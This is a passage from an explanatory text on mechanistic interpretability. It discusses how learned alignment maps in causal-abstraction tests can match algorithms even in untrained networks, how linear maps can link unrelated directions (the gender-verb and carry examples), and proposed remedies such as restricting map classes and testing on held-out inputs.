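1. Give each hidden state that a real input can produce its own code, a list of numbers in which every single entry identifies the input. There are enough real numbers to do this for countably many inputs.
2. Choose one entry to stand for the variable. Since it identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
3. Copy this entry from source to base. One entry now identifies the source and the others identify the base. No real input has such a mixed code, so φ⁻¹ is still free to translate it into any unused hidden state.
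4. Work out what the algorithm would output after this swap, and let φ⁻¹ return an unused hidden state that makes the network give that output.

The map computes the whole algorithm in the last step, when φ⁻¹ turns the mixed code back into a hidden state. In the equality task, the mixed code determines both inputs, so φ⁻¹ can check the source's first pair and the base's second pair for equality, compare the results, and output a hidden state that leads to "yes" or "no". The remaining layers then produce the output they always produce for that hidden state. As with a probe that computes its variable, this is possible because the hidden state retains the input.

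The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, but the construction depends on it only when a swap changes nothing. If base and source are the same input, φ⁻¹ returns the original hidden state and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. For swaps between different inputs, the construction works equally well in a network that can't do the task.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. It does not show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

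### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested what maps can learn in practice on an equality task with four groups of four numbers instead of four bits. Their network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate after training. Their nonlinear maps were reversible networks, in which every step has an exact inverse.

With rotations, the trained network matched the two-comparison algorithm much less closely at the third layer than at earlier layers, but with a more flexible, nonlinear map the match was nearly perfect at every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might therefore wrongly conclude that the comparisons become hard to manipulate late in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

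The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy at the first layer of networks with random weights. In Sutter and colleagues' network, the first layer's hidden state is only a set of weighted sums of the input, so no comparison has happened by that layer, even after training. A rotation can succeed there by copying the differences between the numbers in the first pair of groups, which later layers then check for zero. A successful swap therefore doesn't mean that the network has computed the variable by that layer.

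Flexible maps did not match every algorithm in practice. One algorithm's only intermediate variable was a copy of the first group of numbers, and accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their nonlinear map was too small. When they trained it on 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data.

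Sutter and colleagues' second task uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm records in its one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learn the task, but untrained models of every size reached 100% on the causal test with a nonlinear map at the middle layer.

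Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This is what one would expect if the network gradually took over computation that the map had been doing. The results were similar with most other random seeds, but in one case they found no good map even for a model that had learned the task. They suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

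### Linear maps can also connect the wrong things

A linear map can't carry out the construction in the proof, but it still leaves some freedom. If the block has a single entry, a linear swap amounts to

h′ = h_base + w (r · h_source − r · h_base)

where r is the direction the map reads from and w the direction it writes to, with r · w = 1. In other words, the map joins a linear probe to a push. For a rotation, r and w are the same direction, but for other linear maps they can differ.

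Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how this can create a variable that the network does not use. Suppose one direction, d, separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and a perpendicular direction, s, makes the next verb plural. Both have length 1. Now choose

w = s and r = s + k d

For large k, the push towards a plural verb depends mainly on the subject's gender. The swaps then fit an absurd algorithm, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. They also found such a map for gender and verbs in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do the same by reading and writing along a direction between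 d and s.

Their other example is the carry in two-digit addition. Rotations had failed to find a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that gets over 99% of these problems right. The swaps began to work after Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear step that mixes two of the rotated entries. For example, if the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, replaces the carry in 27 + 64, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

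In the two-dimensional plane that the map had found at layer 20, one direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and moving along the perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing the whole plane barely affected addition accuracy, which was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The carry direction could also be linked to changes other than ten. These results suggest that the map had connected two directions that the model does not normally use together.

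The removal test is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts, and the model may still store a carry in a nonlinear form. But it shows that successful swaps alone are weaker evidence than they seem. If Dalton's learned map had swapped carries in Olmo-3, the result would have needed the same check.

A direction that separates carries is also easy to find. Even a layer that only copies the two units digits has one, which is the sum of those digits. This sum alone does not separate the carry and no-carry groups sharply enough for the theorem, because sums of 9 and 10 are as close together as sums of 8 and 9.

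Sutter, Yao and colleagues relate their result to an older dispute. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a swap can work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive, and they called this an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't necessarily wrong just because it uses such directions. The gender example is harder to defend with that argument, because nobody thinks a competent model chooses "is" or "are" by gender.

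### Restricting the maps

The most common remedy is to allow only certain maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. They argue that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for, especially whether it helps with generalization and prediction. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

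As they point out, this revives the dispute over probe size. The proposed solutions are also familiar from that dispute. Arora and colleagues had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to alignment maps, but these tasks don't detect when a map or a probe has learned the algorithm's rule.

Limiting how much a map can amplify its input would rule out some of the misleading linear maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. If both an alignment map and its inverse had to meet this condition, only rotations and reflections would remain. That would exclude the gender map with a large k, but not a rotation that links the same two directions.

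Another option is to restrict which algorithms are tested. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a presentation that cites Sutter and colleagues, proposes using rules from linguistics to decide which structures are worth testing. This would exclude the rule that gender determines the verb, but it would not help with carries, because they are a sensible hypothesis about addition.

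### Testing on new inputs and untrained networks

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the maps' training data. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The trained model therefore seems to represent who gave the mango in a way that does not depend on particular names, whereas the map for the untrained model had relied on names from its training data.

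Like a control task, this test can't rule out a map that has learned a general rule. In the equality task, the test inputs were fresh random numbers, and the map still scored above 80% on untrained networks. Addition uses only ten digits, so researchers could hold out pairs of digits but would soon run out of new digits.

As with probes, a map's perfect score on an untrained model is a clear warning, but a gap between trained and untrained models is as hard to interpret as it was in Othello. Training can even make the input harder for a map to extract. The two smallest Pythia models, which never learned the naming task, scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models' hidden states bunch together along a few directions late in training.

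*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs by whether swaps between them succeed in both directions. This can show where an imperfect match fails, but if a map computed the right answer for every pair, all the inputs would fall into one group. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies swaps that push hidden states outside the range a network normally produces. Checking for this would expose some bad maps, but a flexible map could still pass by producing a hidden state very close to one that comes from a real input and already gives the desired output.

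### Interventions without a trained swap

Interventions that need no learned map avoid the dispute over map size but have other limits. Swapping individual units fails when a network spreads each variable over many units, and it generally gave the worst results in the equality task. Copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, so a success would not show that the carry was responsible.

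The Othello interventions are a middle case because their directions were learned, but from probes trained only to predict the board. Unlike an alignment map, which learns from the same kind of outcome that later serves as its test, these directions were not tuned to make the model choose the right moves. Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn that a probe's direction might also steer an unrelated output by coincidence. Coincidence is unlikely to explain the Othello results, because they followed the rules of the game across many squares.
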